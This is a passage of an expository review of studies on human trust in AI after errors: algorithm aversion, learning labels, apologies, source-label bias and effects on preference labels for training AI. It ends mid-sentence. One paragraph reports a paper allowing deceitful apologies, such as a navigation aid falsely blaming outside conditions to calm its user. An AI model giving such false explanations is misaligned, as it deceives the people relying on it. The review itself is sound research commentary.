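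Kong and colleagues call the low weight undertrust, but their model assumes that people judge the quality of their own evidence correctly. If people overrated their own knowledge, this would appear in the model as low trust in the AI, because only their trust in the AI relative to their trust in themselves affects which answer they pick. We therefore can't tell from the 0.285 whether these people resembled the radiologists or the fact-checkers.

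People behaved almost identically with the two language models, although one was far better than the other. Correcting the weight they gave the model's answers would have gained GPT-4o's users about 2.6 percentage points and Llama's users almost nothing. A general habit of discounting AI or of favouring one's own first answer would produce this pattern, but a reaction to each model's particular mistakes would not, since the weaker model made more of them. People can also rely on AI too much, for instance by leaving its wrong marks uncorrected.

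### Early and late mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw a series of imperfect forecasts, so the studies can't show whether some mistakes put people off more than others. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) examined the effect of a single mistake. The study showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had classified, either to spot security threats for the military or to protect children on social media. In most groups the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point, and the mistake was either mild or severe. The other groups saw no mistake. Participants then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

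Trust was lowest after a severe mistake on the last image, with an average rating of 2.72, compared with 3.35 after a mild mistake on that image. Averaged over both levels of severity, trust was 3.01 after a late mistake and 3.11 after an early one, so timing mattered little except when the mistake was severe.

If people are judging whether an AI has lasting defects, the timing of a mistake should hardly matter. An AI that gets 13 of 14 images right has the same record whether it fails on the first or the last, unless people suspect that it is getting worse. But an early mistake gives people the chance to see the AI recover before they rate it, which a mistake on the last image does not. One participant, who saw the AI fail on the first image and then get everything right, went from thinking it was a bad tool to calling it "surprisingly really good". Freel and colleagues attribute the effect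 to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events too much weight.

A severe mistake can reasonably lower trust even if it is unlikely to recur. One participant said the AI had "only" made one mistake, "but it was a really big one". This person may have been thinking about the mistake's consequences rather than its cause, like the manager who drops a system because one more wrong letter would do too much damage.

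The pairwise differences were statistically significant only in the military scenario, where a severe final mistake lowered trust by 0.85 compared with no mistake. The corresponding drop in the social media scenario was 0.55, which could be due to chance with only about 23 people in each group. The overall analysis found no significant effect of setting, so these results don't establish that the setting matters. The interaction between severity and timing also weakened (p = 0.08) when Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no mistake.

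The ratings measure stated trust, and participants never had to decide whether to follow the AI's next classification. There was no human classifier for comparison either, so a late and serious mistake by a person might reduce trust just as much. If the order effect carries over to reliance, the measured drop will be larger straight after an AI's error than after people have kept using the system for a while.

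## Does the belief that AI cannot learn cause the loss of trust?

The belief that AI cannot learn probably causes some of the loss of trust. When people have reason to think an algorithm improves, they usually trust it or use it more, and in several experiments this closed most of the gap between the algorithm and a human. But an improving algorithm is likely to be more accurate next time, so few of the experiments can show whether people changed their minds about why it had erred or just expected better answers.

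Dietvorst and colleagues list algorithms' inability to learn as one proposed cause of algorithm aversion, an idea they trace to a 1979 article by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. Their own participants thought that humans learn better from mistakes than algorithms do, and experiments that change this belief can show whether it affects reliance. If people abandon an algorithm because they think its defect is permanent, evidence that it learns should make them willing to use it again. So should evidence that the error had an outside cause, such as a blurred payslip. Evidence of learning should make less difference to people's trust in a human adviser, whom they already expect to learn.

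### Watching an adviser improve

In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) asked 452 people in the US to imagine managing a call centre and forecast how many calls would come in on a given day. Participants saw six facts about the day, such as whether a promotion was running. They made eight practice forecasts and learned the true number after each. On the ninth forecast, which determined their bonus, they gave an estimate, saw an adviser's estimate and could then revise their own. The adviser was either an "Industry Expert" or "Prediction Software".

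The adviser was either an expert or software, and both made identical forecasts. One group first saw a forecast from the adviser in the ninth round, while the others had already seen its eight practice forecasts. For some of those who saw the practice forecasts, the adviser's error stayed at around 5.5%, and for the rest it fell from 12% to about 4.5%.

| What participants had seen | Weight on expert's advice | Weight on software's advice |
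|---|---|---|
| No earlier forecasts | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Steady errors | 64.2% | 39.9% |
| Shrinking errors | 54.9% | 63.6% |

Participants who had watched the software make steady errors gave its advice much less weight than those who hadn't seen it perform. Those who had watched it improve gave it 24 points more weight than those who had seen steady errors, as the theory predicts, but the weights varied so widely among participants that this difference is only about a third of a standard deviation. After steady errors, the difference in weight given to the expert and the software was only marginally significant. Part of the contrast between expert and software also comes from participants relying less on the improving expert than on the steady one, which the theory doesn't predict and which may be chance.

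The improving adviser was less accurate over the eight rounds, with an average error of 6.3%, so participants weren't simply favouring the adviser with the better overall record. They may have been favouring the one that had been more accurate recently. Berger and colleagues tried to rule this out by giving both advisers the same error in the last practice round, but the improving adviser was more accurate in the few rounds before that. In a pretest, 267 other people rated the improving advisers as learning more, but the main experiment did not test whether that belief caused the change in reliance.

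### Records and labels

In *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) measured how well people think algorithms learn from mistakes. They ran seven preregistered studies with about 2,500 participants in total. In one, 200 people read that either a psychologist or an algorithm had got 80% of its personality assessments right. They trusted the psychologist slightly more (4.99 against 4.62 out of 7) and thought the psychologist much better able to learn from mistakes (5.77 against 4.48). The algorithm's 4.48 is still above the midpoint of the scale, so on average they thought it could learn, but less well than a human.

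In the next study, with 400 people, half saw the same 80% figure and half saw a record that improved from 60% correct in the first three months to 70% in the first six months and 80% in the first year.

| | Algorithm, 80% | Algorithm, improving | Psychologist, 80% | Psychologist, improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 4.48 | 5.00 | 4.96 | 4.97 |
| Can learn from mistakes (1–7) | 4.48 | 5.87 | 5.76 | 6.08 |

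The improving record raised trust in the algorithm to the level of trust in the psychologist, but made no difference to trust in the psychologist. In both studies, the belief about learning statistically accounted for some or all of the gap in trust. However, participants rated their trust before they rated the ability to learn, so some may have chosen their second rating to fit their first.

Reich and colleagues then asked 300 people to choose whether a psychologist or an algorithm would assess someone's personality more accurately, and told them that the right choice could win them a dollar. Only 26.7% chose the algorithm when they knew nothing about it. This rose to 50.5% when they read that it was right 80% of the time, and to 66.3% when they read that it had improved to 80%. The accuracy figure alone therefore increased reliance by more than the evidence of learning added, even though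 it meant that one assessment in five was wrong. Reading a summary of an algorithm's errors evidently affects people differently from watching it make them, at least when they have no accuracy figures for the human.

People can be more willing to use an algorithm when it is described as "learning". When 200 people were asked to judge the quality of an artwork, 43.6% handed the job to the algorithm when it was called "an algorithm" and 66.7% when it was called "a machine learning algorithm". Chacon, Kausel and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in *Preventing algorithm aversion*, which reports five studies with 1,167 participants, who earned money for doing well on financial or health-related tasks. Participants used algorithms with a "learning" label more than algorithms without one. Once the advice was accurate enough, further gains in accuracy also increased use of the labelled algorithms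 more. But Chacon and colleagues use "learning" to mean that predictions become more precise over time, so people who understand the label that way have been given a reason to expect better advice. People may also prefer a "machine learning" algorithm because the term sounds more modern.

### When the human improves too

*No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments and a pilot with 905 participants in total. In three of the experiments, people rated how strongly they would recommend a candidate for a job. The candidate was either a person or an AI system, and had either performed well throughout or started badly and improved to the same level. Some participants saw photographs of early and recent tattoos, and others saw graphs of performance. In the pooled data from these three experiments, the preference for humans was 0.79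 points smaller for candidates who had improved than for those who had performed well throughout.

That result supports the idea that evidence of learning restores trust in AI if ratings of the AI rose, but the preference for humans can also shrink because ratings of the human fell. The ratings used a scale from 1 to 10, and the published coefficients let us work out which happened.

| Experiment | Human's lead, steady | Human's lead, improving | AI's gain from improving | Human's gain from improving |
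|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: tattoo photographs, 208 people | 0.33 | −0.01 | −0.95 | −1.29 |
| 2: graphs for four jobs, 195 people | 0.80 | 0.11 | +0.88 | +0.19 |
| 4: tattoo photographs or graphs, 391 people | 1.75 | 0.57 | +0.43 | −0.75 |

Only the second experiment clearly fits the theory, because improvement helped the AI a good deal and the human hardly at all. In the fourth, the human's lead over the AI shrank mostly because people rated human tattooists lower when they had improved. In the first, people rated both lower when they had improved, and the difference in the human's lead could be due to chance. A tattoo is permanent, so customers may care more about the chance of getting one as bad as the artist's early work than about the artist's progress. The separate estimates of how much improvement helped the AI and the human are imprecise, especially in the fourth experiment, but they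 show that a smaller preference for humans needn't mean more trust in AI.

Participants in the first experiment also showed no overall preference for human tattooists. Those who rated the AI had read a definition of artificial intelligence that mentioned learning and "improving performance", so perhaps they already believed that AI can learn, which the improving record was supposed to convince them of.

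The third experiment came closest to measuring attribution. Milczarski and colleagues asked 52 people to rate whether a performance was due to innate talent (1) or learned skill (10). The average rating was 5.45 for steady performance and 7.74 for improving performance, so people credit learned skill more when performance improves. But all the performers were human, so the experiment doesn't show that people draw the same inference about AI.

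### Learning or accuracy?

An improving record can raise trust without anyone thinking about causes. Someone who sees 60%, 70% and 80% may guess that 90% comes next. Reich and colleagues' figures support that guess because they are cumulative. If the algorithm was right 60% of the time in the first three months and 70% in the first six, then, assuming a constant workload, it was right 80% of the time in months four to six. By the same reasoning, 80% over the full year means it was right 90% of the time in the second half. The "80%" algorithm and the one that improved "to 80%" were equally accurate over the year, but by the end the second was making half as many mistakes as the first.

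Reich and colleagues' last study avoids this problem. Participants read either that 65% of the artworks chosen by an online gallery's algorithm had sold, or that the share had risen from 55% two years ago to 60% last year and 65% this year. The improving algorithm had only matched the other one this year and had done worse before. People still leaned towards it more, with an average of 47.7 against 41.0 on a scale from 0 (wanting a human curator to pick a piece for them) to 100 (wanting the algorithm to). Both averages are below 50, so people leaned slightly towards the curator even when the algorithm was improving. Participants could still have expected the improving algorithm to reach 70% next year.

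Records of improvement raised trust in an algorithm but the same records did not raise trust in a human psychologist, which is the best evidence that beliefs about learning matter. If people were only extending a trend, both should have gained equal trust. The simplest explanation is that people already assume a psychologist will improve, so they learned nothing new from the record.

Expected accuracy is also only partly a rival explanation. On Weiner's account, someone who thinks a fault is temporary should expect fewer errors, and so rely on the system more. But people can expect fewer errors without having any view about the fault. In their second and third studies, Reich and colleagues measured perceived learning as a link to trust, but they didn't ask participants how accurate they expected the next assessment to be, or whether a particular error would happen again.

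Belanche and colleagues asked people how likely a robot waiter was to fail again, and hearing that it learned over time barely changed their answers. The "machine learning" label may therefore raise trust in some other way. Dai and colleagues found that people see AI as inflexible, but this shows only that the belief accompanies the loss of trust.

Researchers can reduce aversion to algorithms without mentioning learning. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments on ways to do so. The average benefit was modest, at 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting where people use the algorithm worked best, at 0.55. The approaches that Capogrosso and colleagues call promising include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and presenting the task as more objective. Neither gives people a reason to think that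 a defect has gone away. People may also judge algorithms more harshly because using one is not the conventional way to do the job, a possibility that Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) examine in two studies with 1,199 people in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*.

A cleaner experiment would keep the system's record the same and change only the cause of its error. Suppose caseworkers see an AI system get 19 files right and one wrong, and the wrong one involves a second job. Half learn that the system applied the second-job rule incorrectly, and half that the payslip was illegible. If the cause matters to them, the first group should stop relying on the system for second jobs but not for other files, and the second group should keep relying on it except when a scan is hard to read.

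### Blaming the circumstances

Experiments on explanations and apologies come closer to this design because they change what people are told about an error but not the error itself. In three early studies, published in 2003 by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with help from an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, the students distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had been told why it might err. Knowing the reason made them trust and rely on it more.

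*Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a 2026 paper in *AI & Society*, compares apologies that give different reasons for a mistake. According to OwnYourAI's summary, participants received estimates of someone's weight (an objective task) or attractiveness (a subjective one) from an AI or a human expert. After several accurate estimates, the adviser made an obvious mistake, then offered no apology, a simple apology or an apology with a reason. The reason was either internal, for instance that the tool "does not yet support" certain features of the image, or external, for instance that the information fed into the AI had not included similar images.

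A simple apology from the AI did not restore reliance. On the objective task, the external reason restored more reliance than the internal one, and it worked better for the AI than for the human expert. On the subjective task, giving a reason made no difference. Overall, after an error and an apology, the weight people gave the advice fell by 0.45 for the AI and by 0.34 for the human.

People relied on the AI again when the reason placed the cause outside it, which fits the attribution account, but the difference in stability between the two reasons does not. The internal reason, "does not yet support", suggests that the fault is temporary, whereas an AI that has never seen similar images will keep failing on them until somebody retrains it. If people relied on the AI according to how long they thought the fault would last, the internal reason should have worked better. OwnYourAI suggests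 that people assume an AI's competence is fixed, in which case they would not believe that it was going to improve. People may also have taken the external reason to mean that the AI worked well on ordinary images.

The preference for external reasons may apply only to AI that seems like a machine. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust*, Kim and Song had 193 people play five rounds of an investment game with advice from an AI agent, which later apologised for letting them down. According to the summary in *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), a machine-like agent restored trust better when it blamed its circumstances, and a human-like agent did so when it blamed itself. *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study of 37 people, found that AI agents that accepted the blame and apologised sincerely seemed more intelligent and likeable than agents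 that blamed others. The sample was small, and the study's result concerns opinions of the agents, not reliance on them. It may also not extend to agents that blame a lack of data, which is less rude than blaming another person.

### Apologies and technical explanations

Attempts to repair trust can affect people's stated trust in a system differently from their later use of it. TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair* describes an experiment by Björn Konopka and Manuel Wiesche in which 261 people used a chatbot that failed. Some chatbots then responded as a person might, by apologising or asking what they had got wrong. Others gave a technical explanation of either what had led to the answer or how a different input would have changed it. Both approaches restored stated trust about equally well, but significantly more people kept using the chatbots that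 gave technical explanations.

Beliefs about lasting defects alone can't easily explain this. Knowing which details led to a wrong answer can help people judge when the next answer is safe to use. That is a good reason to keep using a chatbot that still makes mistakes, even though knowing the details doesn't mean the fault will disappear and may even show that it won't.

Ashktorab and colleagues showed 162 people three conversations in which a user catches a chatbot in a mistake: a booking time in the wrong time zone, a reference to an article that doesn't exist, or career advice based on the user's sex. The chatbot corrected itself with a bare "I'm sorry", an apology that acknowledged the harm or an apology that explained the cause. People generally preferred the explanation, but they preferred the acknowledgement of harm for the sexist advice and had no clear favourite for the invented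 article. The study measured only which apology people preferred, so it doesn't show whether they went on to rely on the chatbot.

The explanations described different causes. For the booking error, the chatbot said it had failed to account for a time difference, which sounds like a slip. For the article, it said that it produces answers from patterns in its training data without checking them, which is how it always works. That explanation is honest, but it gives the user reason to expect more invented articles. Ashktorab and colleagues themselves attribute the lack of a favourite to uncertainty. Participants also said they would be more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the booking error than after either of the others. Asking about trust in the next answer is close to asking whether the error will recur, although the errors also differ in ways other than how lasting they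 seem.

When asked to explain how much agency chatbots have, only about 15% of these people mentioned that AI develops or improves over time, while two-thirds described it in mechanical terms.

### Explanations that work without being true

An explanation can restore trust whether or not it is correct. In Dzindolet and colleagues' studies, knowing why the aid might err increased reliance even when that reliance was unwarranted. In the *AI & Society* experiments, the researchers staged the mistake and attached different reasons to it, so accuracy does not explain why the external reason worked better. OwnYourAI reports that the paper allows for deceitful apologies in special cases, such as a navigation aid that attributes its error to outside conditions to keep its user calm.

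The "learning" label can also mislead users about whether a system learns after release. Reich and colleagues argue that companies can justifiably describe almost any current algorithm as machine learning, because almost all are constantly updated. But Berger and colleagues distinguish systems that learn only before release from those that keep learning in use. A language model normally belongs to the first group, since its weights don't change between versions. Calling it a machine learning system is accurate, but for most chatbots it would be false to add that the system "learns more" with each mistake, as one of Reich and colleagues' descriptions did. A user who has just seen an error cares about that added claim.

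If caseworkers at the benefits office trust the AI system again, that therefore doesn't show that anyone has found the fault. If the AI system's explanation for the wrong letter is a bad scan, caseworkers may go back to relying on it for second-job files even though it has been misinterpreting the rule all along.

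## Do people judge the same work differently when told it is AI's?

People often judge the same work differently when told it is AI's, but not always more harshly. They feel less understood by a sympathetic message, and believe a headline less, if they think AI wrote it. Their ratings of advertisements and advice hardly change. In an experiment that deliberately included an unfairly low mark, teachers raised the mark by less when they thought it came from an AI system rather than a colleague.

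### Changing only the label

Researchers test for attribution bias by showing people the same work and varying only the source label, which is what people are told about who produced it. Comparing opinions of AI letters and clerks' letters would reveal little about bias, because the letters may differ in quality. Instead, a randomly chosen half of an office's caseworkers check a letter they are told a clerk wrote, and the other half check the same letter but are told an AI system wrote it. If the two groups' judgements differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from what they believe about clerks and AI systems.

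The design doesn't show why the label affects the scores. Caseworkers might mark the letter down when it is labelled as AI's because they expect mistakes in it, because they think nobody took any trouble over it, or because they object to the office using AI at all. With only two groups, the researchers also can't tell whether caseworkers are marking AI down or marking people up, since either would give the letter labelled as the clerk's the higher score. To find out, they would need a third group to judge the letter without a label.

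For *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, Zhang and Gosline (2023) had ChatGPT-4 and ten professional writers at a large consulting firm write advertisements for five products and persuasive messages for five campaigns, such as one to get people to recycle. A writer or the model wrote some of the texts alone. For the others, one of them started from the other's version. A group of online participants who didn't know who had written what preferred the texts that ChatGPT-4 had written alone or finished.

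Naming the source narrowed that lead but didn't reverse it. The lead narrowed because people rated the professionals' own texts higher once they knew a professional had written them. Learning that AI had written a text, or helped with it, didn't change its rating. Zhang and Gosline call this human favouritism. In a study with only two groups, it would have looked like prejudice against AI. A further group was told that the texts came from top professionals and a state-of-the-art model, but not which had written each one. This group gave no higher ratings than people who were told nothing about the source, so the effect doesn't seem to be a general respect for expertise.

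### Where an AI label lowers ratings

The penalty for being labelled as AI is clearest when people want something from a message besides its words. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) tested the effect of who wrote a message separately from the effect of who the recipient thought wrote it. Messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, but people felt less heard when they realised that a message came from AI. The two effects roughly cancelled out. According to a summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people felt equally heard by AI and by humans when the labels were accurate.

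*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes another experiment, in which AI wrote all the replies and each was randomly labelled as human or AI. People found the replies labelled as human more empathetic. The more they suspected that the supposed human had used AI to edit a reply, the less empathetic they found it, so suspicion alone may lower ratings.

Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) draw on mind perception theory, which concerns what people think other beings can feel and do. People see AI as unable to feel or care, and feeling and caring are what make another person's support effective. On this view, someone who values a sympathetic message partly as a sign that another person cares will get less from the same words if a machine wrote them. It's hard to call that a bias, because a machine's message is weaker evidence that anybody cares.

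Headlines are different because readers mainly want to know whether they are true. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK. An AI label made people think a headline was less accurate and less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. Participants didn't take "AI-generated" to mean "false". Altay and Gilardi attribute the effect to participants assuming that AI had done the whole job by itself. That is a reasonable guess, but the label also lowered belief in true headlines that people had written.

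People may think less of AI as an author of advice without thinking less of the advice. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* (2023) reports four preregistered studies with 3,308 people in the US. Those who knew that advice on societal or personal problems came from AI rated its author as less competent, but they did not rate the advice lower and were just as willing to share and follow it.

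That result is surprising because people tend to say they prefer human advice. In *Me vs. the machine?*, 283 people rated whether they would prefer advice from AI (0) or a human (100) on ten topics. The average was 63, with the strongest preference for humans on dating and relationships, and only technology and software leaned towards AI. But these people rated the sources without seeing any advice, and someone who would rather ask a person can still recognise good advice from a machine.

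Knowing the source seems to make a bigger difference in studies of health messages. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a study in which people rated AI's pro-vaccination messages above real ones from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) when they didn't know the sources, but preferred the CDC's when they did. However, the CDC is a national health authority, so its reputation may explain some of the reversal.

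### An unfairly low mark

None of these texts contained a planted mistake, so the results don't show how people treat an AI's errors. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, built an error into their preregistered experiment. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise in their own subject, with a mark of 5 out of 10 from either a colleague or an AI grading system. Beside it, a checklist showed which of the exercise's five parts the student had answered correctly. The 5 was too harsh for some teachers' exercises, which had four correct parts and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the others, which had only one and deserved a 2.

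Each teacher saw one version and entered the mark they thought the work deserved. Goulas and colleagues measured how far this mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points out, and one who corrected it fully would be 0 points out.

| Mark of 5 | Average error left, colleague's mark | Average error left, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
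| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

After teachers reviewed harsh marks, the remaining error was 22% larger under the AI label. That percentage is based on a difference of 0.30, adjusted for the teachers' county, subject, age, experience and other characteristics. The unadjusted difference between the two averages is 0.20, or about 14%. On average, both groups removed roughly half of the original error. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers left the harsh mark unchanged more often when they thought it came from an AI, but smaller corrections could produce the same averages.

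Goulas and colleagues detected no difference for lenient marks, but the estimate is so imprecise that its interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, in either direction. Judging by the two estimates alone, the difference between the effects for harsh and lenient marks could be due to chance, although they report that it was statistically significant when they analysed all the teachers together. The public part of their preregistration, Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024), *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, describes the human and AI groups but doesn't mention harsh and lenient marks. The evidence that the AI label protects harsh errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that it protects only harsh errors.

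The teachers probably didn't overlook the mistake, since the checklist made the fair mark easy to work out. Goulas and colleagues say that the design isolates a reluctance to overrule the AI. But no group saw an unlabelled 5, so the result could equally reflect a readiness to overrule colleagues. A teacher may suspect that a colleague who marked too low was in a bad mood or disliked the student, and so readily correct the mark, but few teachers would suspect software of either.

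The difference was clearest among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, those in the humanities and those confident with technology. Some of the subgroup comparisons are too imprecise to show that the groups differ.

### What the teachers thought of the grader

After entering their own mark, the teachers rated the grader's ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and reasoning from −5 to +5. They rated the AI lower than the colleague whether the mark was harsh or lenient. When it was lenient, the gap was around 2 points on several of these qualities. Megalokonomou told Dolan that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant" (*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, 2026). Evidently, people with a low opinion of an AI system won't necessarily check its work more strictly.

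Ratings of the colleague depended on whether the mark was harsh or lenient, but ratings of the AI did not. Goulas and colleagues take this to mean that teachers see algorithms as "fixed rule-based entities". This is the closest the experiment comes to measuring stability, but it is weak evidence, because each teacher saw only one mark and so never saw a grader change. A simpler explanation is that teachers may have taken a colleague's leniency, but not an AI's, as kindness to the student. They apparently did think better of a lenient colleague than of a harsh one, since the published averages, which combine the two labels, are higher for lenient marks on all five qualities.

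If teachers do see AI as following fixed rules, that belief could have two effects, though nobody has tested this. Teachers who have recognised an AI's answer as a failure may expect the same rule to produce the same failure again, as readers did with the hotel robot. Those still deciding whether an answer is wrong may assume that a rule lies behind it and hesitate to change it, which could leave errors uncorrected.

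Goulas and colleagues looked for an explanation with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the label's effect passes through some third thing, such as perceived ability. The estimate is a product:

indirect effect = (label's effect on perceived ability) × (perceived ability's link to the error left)

For harsh marks, the indirect effect through ability was 0.218, or 73% of the total effect of 0.30, and the indirect effect through responsibility was 0.143, or 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap and the researchers tested them separately. They conclude that teachers left harsh marks unchanged when they thought the AI was competent and accountable. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou attributes this to people interpreting strictness as competence.

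The main weakness of this analysis is that teachers rated the grader after choosing a mark. Some may have adjusted their ratings to justify the choice, as may also have happened in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies. Goulas and colleagues had a good reason for this order, since asking about the grader first could have influenced the mark, and they describe the result as suggestive.

The results are also hard to reconcile. If the AI label lowered perceived ability, as the average ratings indicate, the first term of the product is negative. The indirect effect can then be positive only if the second term is also negative, meaning that teachers left more of the error when they thought the grader less able. Goulas and colleagues' explanation is the opposite, and requires the AI label to have raised perceived ability. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics could conceivably reverse the difference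 in ratings, but unless it does, the analysis gives little reason to think that teachers corrected the AI's harsh marks less because they respected its competence.

### Doctors and a wrong classification

People can also keep trusting an AI's mistake after seeing evidence against it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The classification was wrong, because the drug worked equally well for both groups. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient, saw at once whether the patient recovered, and at the end rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

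In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect and the correct rating was 0.

| | "High sensitivity" | "Low sensitivity" |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 |
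| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, physicians treated the supposedly sensitive patients more often and thought that the drug worked better for them. They also failed to notice that the second drug did nothing. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, so they had only about three untreated patients to compare them with. The ratings of 69.5 and 67.6 are close to the 70% recovery rate among treated patients, so many physicians may have reported that rate instead of the difference the drug made.

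Neither experiment had a group that believed a human had classified the patients, so the results don't show that the AI label caused the mistake. An earlier study suggests that a wrong classification can mislead people without the AI label. In *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025) gave a similar task to 99 members of the public and did not attribute the classification to an AI. Participants again rated the drug as more effective for the "highly sensitive" patients, even when they had plenty of money to treat everyone. It was also reasonable for the physicians to defer somewhat to the classification, since they knew nothing about the disease and could assume that whoever built it knew more.

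In another experiment, doctors gave an AI too little weight. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) had 372 Danish primary care physicians judge cases of possible urinary tract infection before and after seeing a new piece of evidence. The evidence was equally accurate for everyone, but some were told it was an AI prediction and others that it was the result of a common dipstick test. Physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third largely ignored it.

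This comparison uses a familiar test rather than a person, so it may show caution about new tools more than a view of machines. The opposite results of the two sets of experiments could also be due to differences in what participants already knew and when they formed their own opinions. The Danish physicians knew the illness and had formed an opinion before they saw the AI's prediction. The other physicians had no relevant knowledge and saw the AI's classification before making each decision. The Greek teachers also saw the wrong mark before they gave their own.

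### One tutor under two labels

Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, applied the source label to a whole conversation. They gave 27 computer science students in introductory courses two tutoring sessions by text chat, telling them that one was with a human and the other with an AI. The same human tutor ran both, following the same guidelines. The tutor knew which label applied for the first ten students, but not for the rest.

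The students liked both tutors. Their median ratings were higher for the "human" on sense of connection (19 against 16 out of 24) and enjoyment (11 against 10 out of 12). The median rating for how competent the sessions made them feel was the same for both. None of the differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing four of them. In interviews, 11 students questioned whether an AI could offer real connection or care, which fits the experiments on sympathetic messages.

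The tutor made some unplanned mistakes, which students mentioned equally often under each label and usually excused. Two students based their excuse on what they thought the tutor was. When the "AI" accepted a description of some code that was the opposite of what the code did, one student called the mistake "expected", because "AI doesn't remember a lot". Another said "We humans make mistakes" after the "human" rejected a correct answer and then quickly took that back.

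Both explanations attribute the mistake to the tutor, but a student who thinks that AI has a poor memory has a specific, lasting fault in mind and should expect more mistakes of the same kind, while one who thinks that humans make mistakes should expect only an occasional slip, from anyone. The worry about attribution bias predicts this pattern, and the two students were judging the same person. But the mistakes were different, and only the "human" tutor had corrected its own. Vu and colleagues found no consistent difference in how students reacted to mistakes under the two labels, and treat these comments as a reason for further research.

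People can also excuse a failure when they think the tutor is an AI, because they expect less of it. One student opened the "human" session with a joking "o captain my captain", and was frustrated when the tutor stuck to the script. The student said this was less frustrating if they assumed the tutor was really an AI. Several students suspected that the "human" was an AI, and the researchers didn't check how many believed the labels, so the label's effect may be larger than it appears from the ratings.

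### Is it attribution?

Beliefs about why AI makes mistakes can't easily explain the lower ratings for sympathetic messages and headlines, because the work didn't have to contain a mistake to be rated lower. People marked the work down because they thought an AI couldn't offer something, such as care, or because of how they thought the AI had produced the text. A low rating for work labelled as AI's is therefore not in itself a sign of attribution bias.

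People also form attributions about work that contains no mistakes, and these may account for some of the penalty. Vu and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Lipnevich and Smith in which some students who believed a computer had assessed their essays discounted its praise because they thought it had been programmed to praise everybody. This is an example of Kelley's discounting principle. Whether the students were wrong to discount the praise depends on whether the program had really assessed their essays.

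Teachers' responses to the harsh marks count against the idea that people are quick to see lasting defects in AI. If teachers had thought the AI's marking was permanently faulty, they should have corrected its harsh marks more than a colleague's, but they corrected them less. Attribution could still play a part if teachers put the colleague's harshness down to a passing mood and the AI's down to a considered standard, but Goulas and colleagues didn't ask what had caused the marks.

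These results also don't carry over directly to raters who compare two AI outputs, because both outputs have the same source. If people attribute AI mistakes to lasting defects, an AI label should lower the rating of a piece of work more when it contains a visible mistake than when it doesn't. This prediction remains untested even for work with a human or AI label, because the experiments on text had no planted mistakes and every mark that Goulas and colleagues showed to teachers was wrong.

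## Does the bias reach the preference labels used to train AI?

Nobody has shown that the bias reaches preference labels. No published experiment seems to have asked raters why an AI's answer went wrong and recorded which answer they preferred. The argument that it does rests on the mathematics of preference labels and on studies of related problems.

A rater who thinks equally badly of everything an AI writes does not distort the preference labels, because the penalty cancels out when the rater compares two AI answers. The bias distorts the labels only if it penalises one answer more than the other, as it would if raters were especially severe towards conspicuous mistakes.

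### What cancels and what doesn't

To turn raters' choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians. It gives each answer a score, *r*, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

This is the logistic function. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of 0.5 makes it 62%, and a lead of 2 makes it 88%. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) points out that developers who fit a reward model this way also tend to assume that one label per pair is enough, because a different rater or a different way of asking would lead to the same scores.

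Now suppose a rater takes *c* points off every answer because an AI wrote it. The difference between the two scores becomes:

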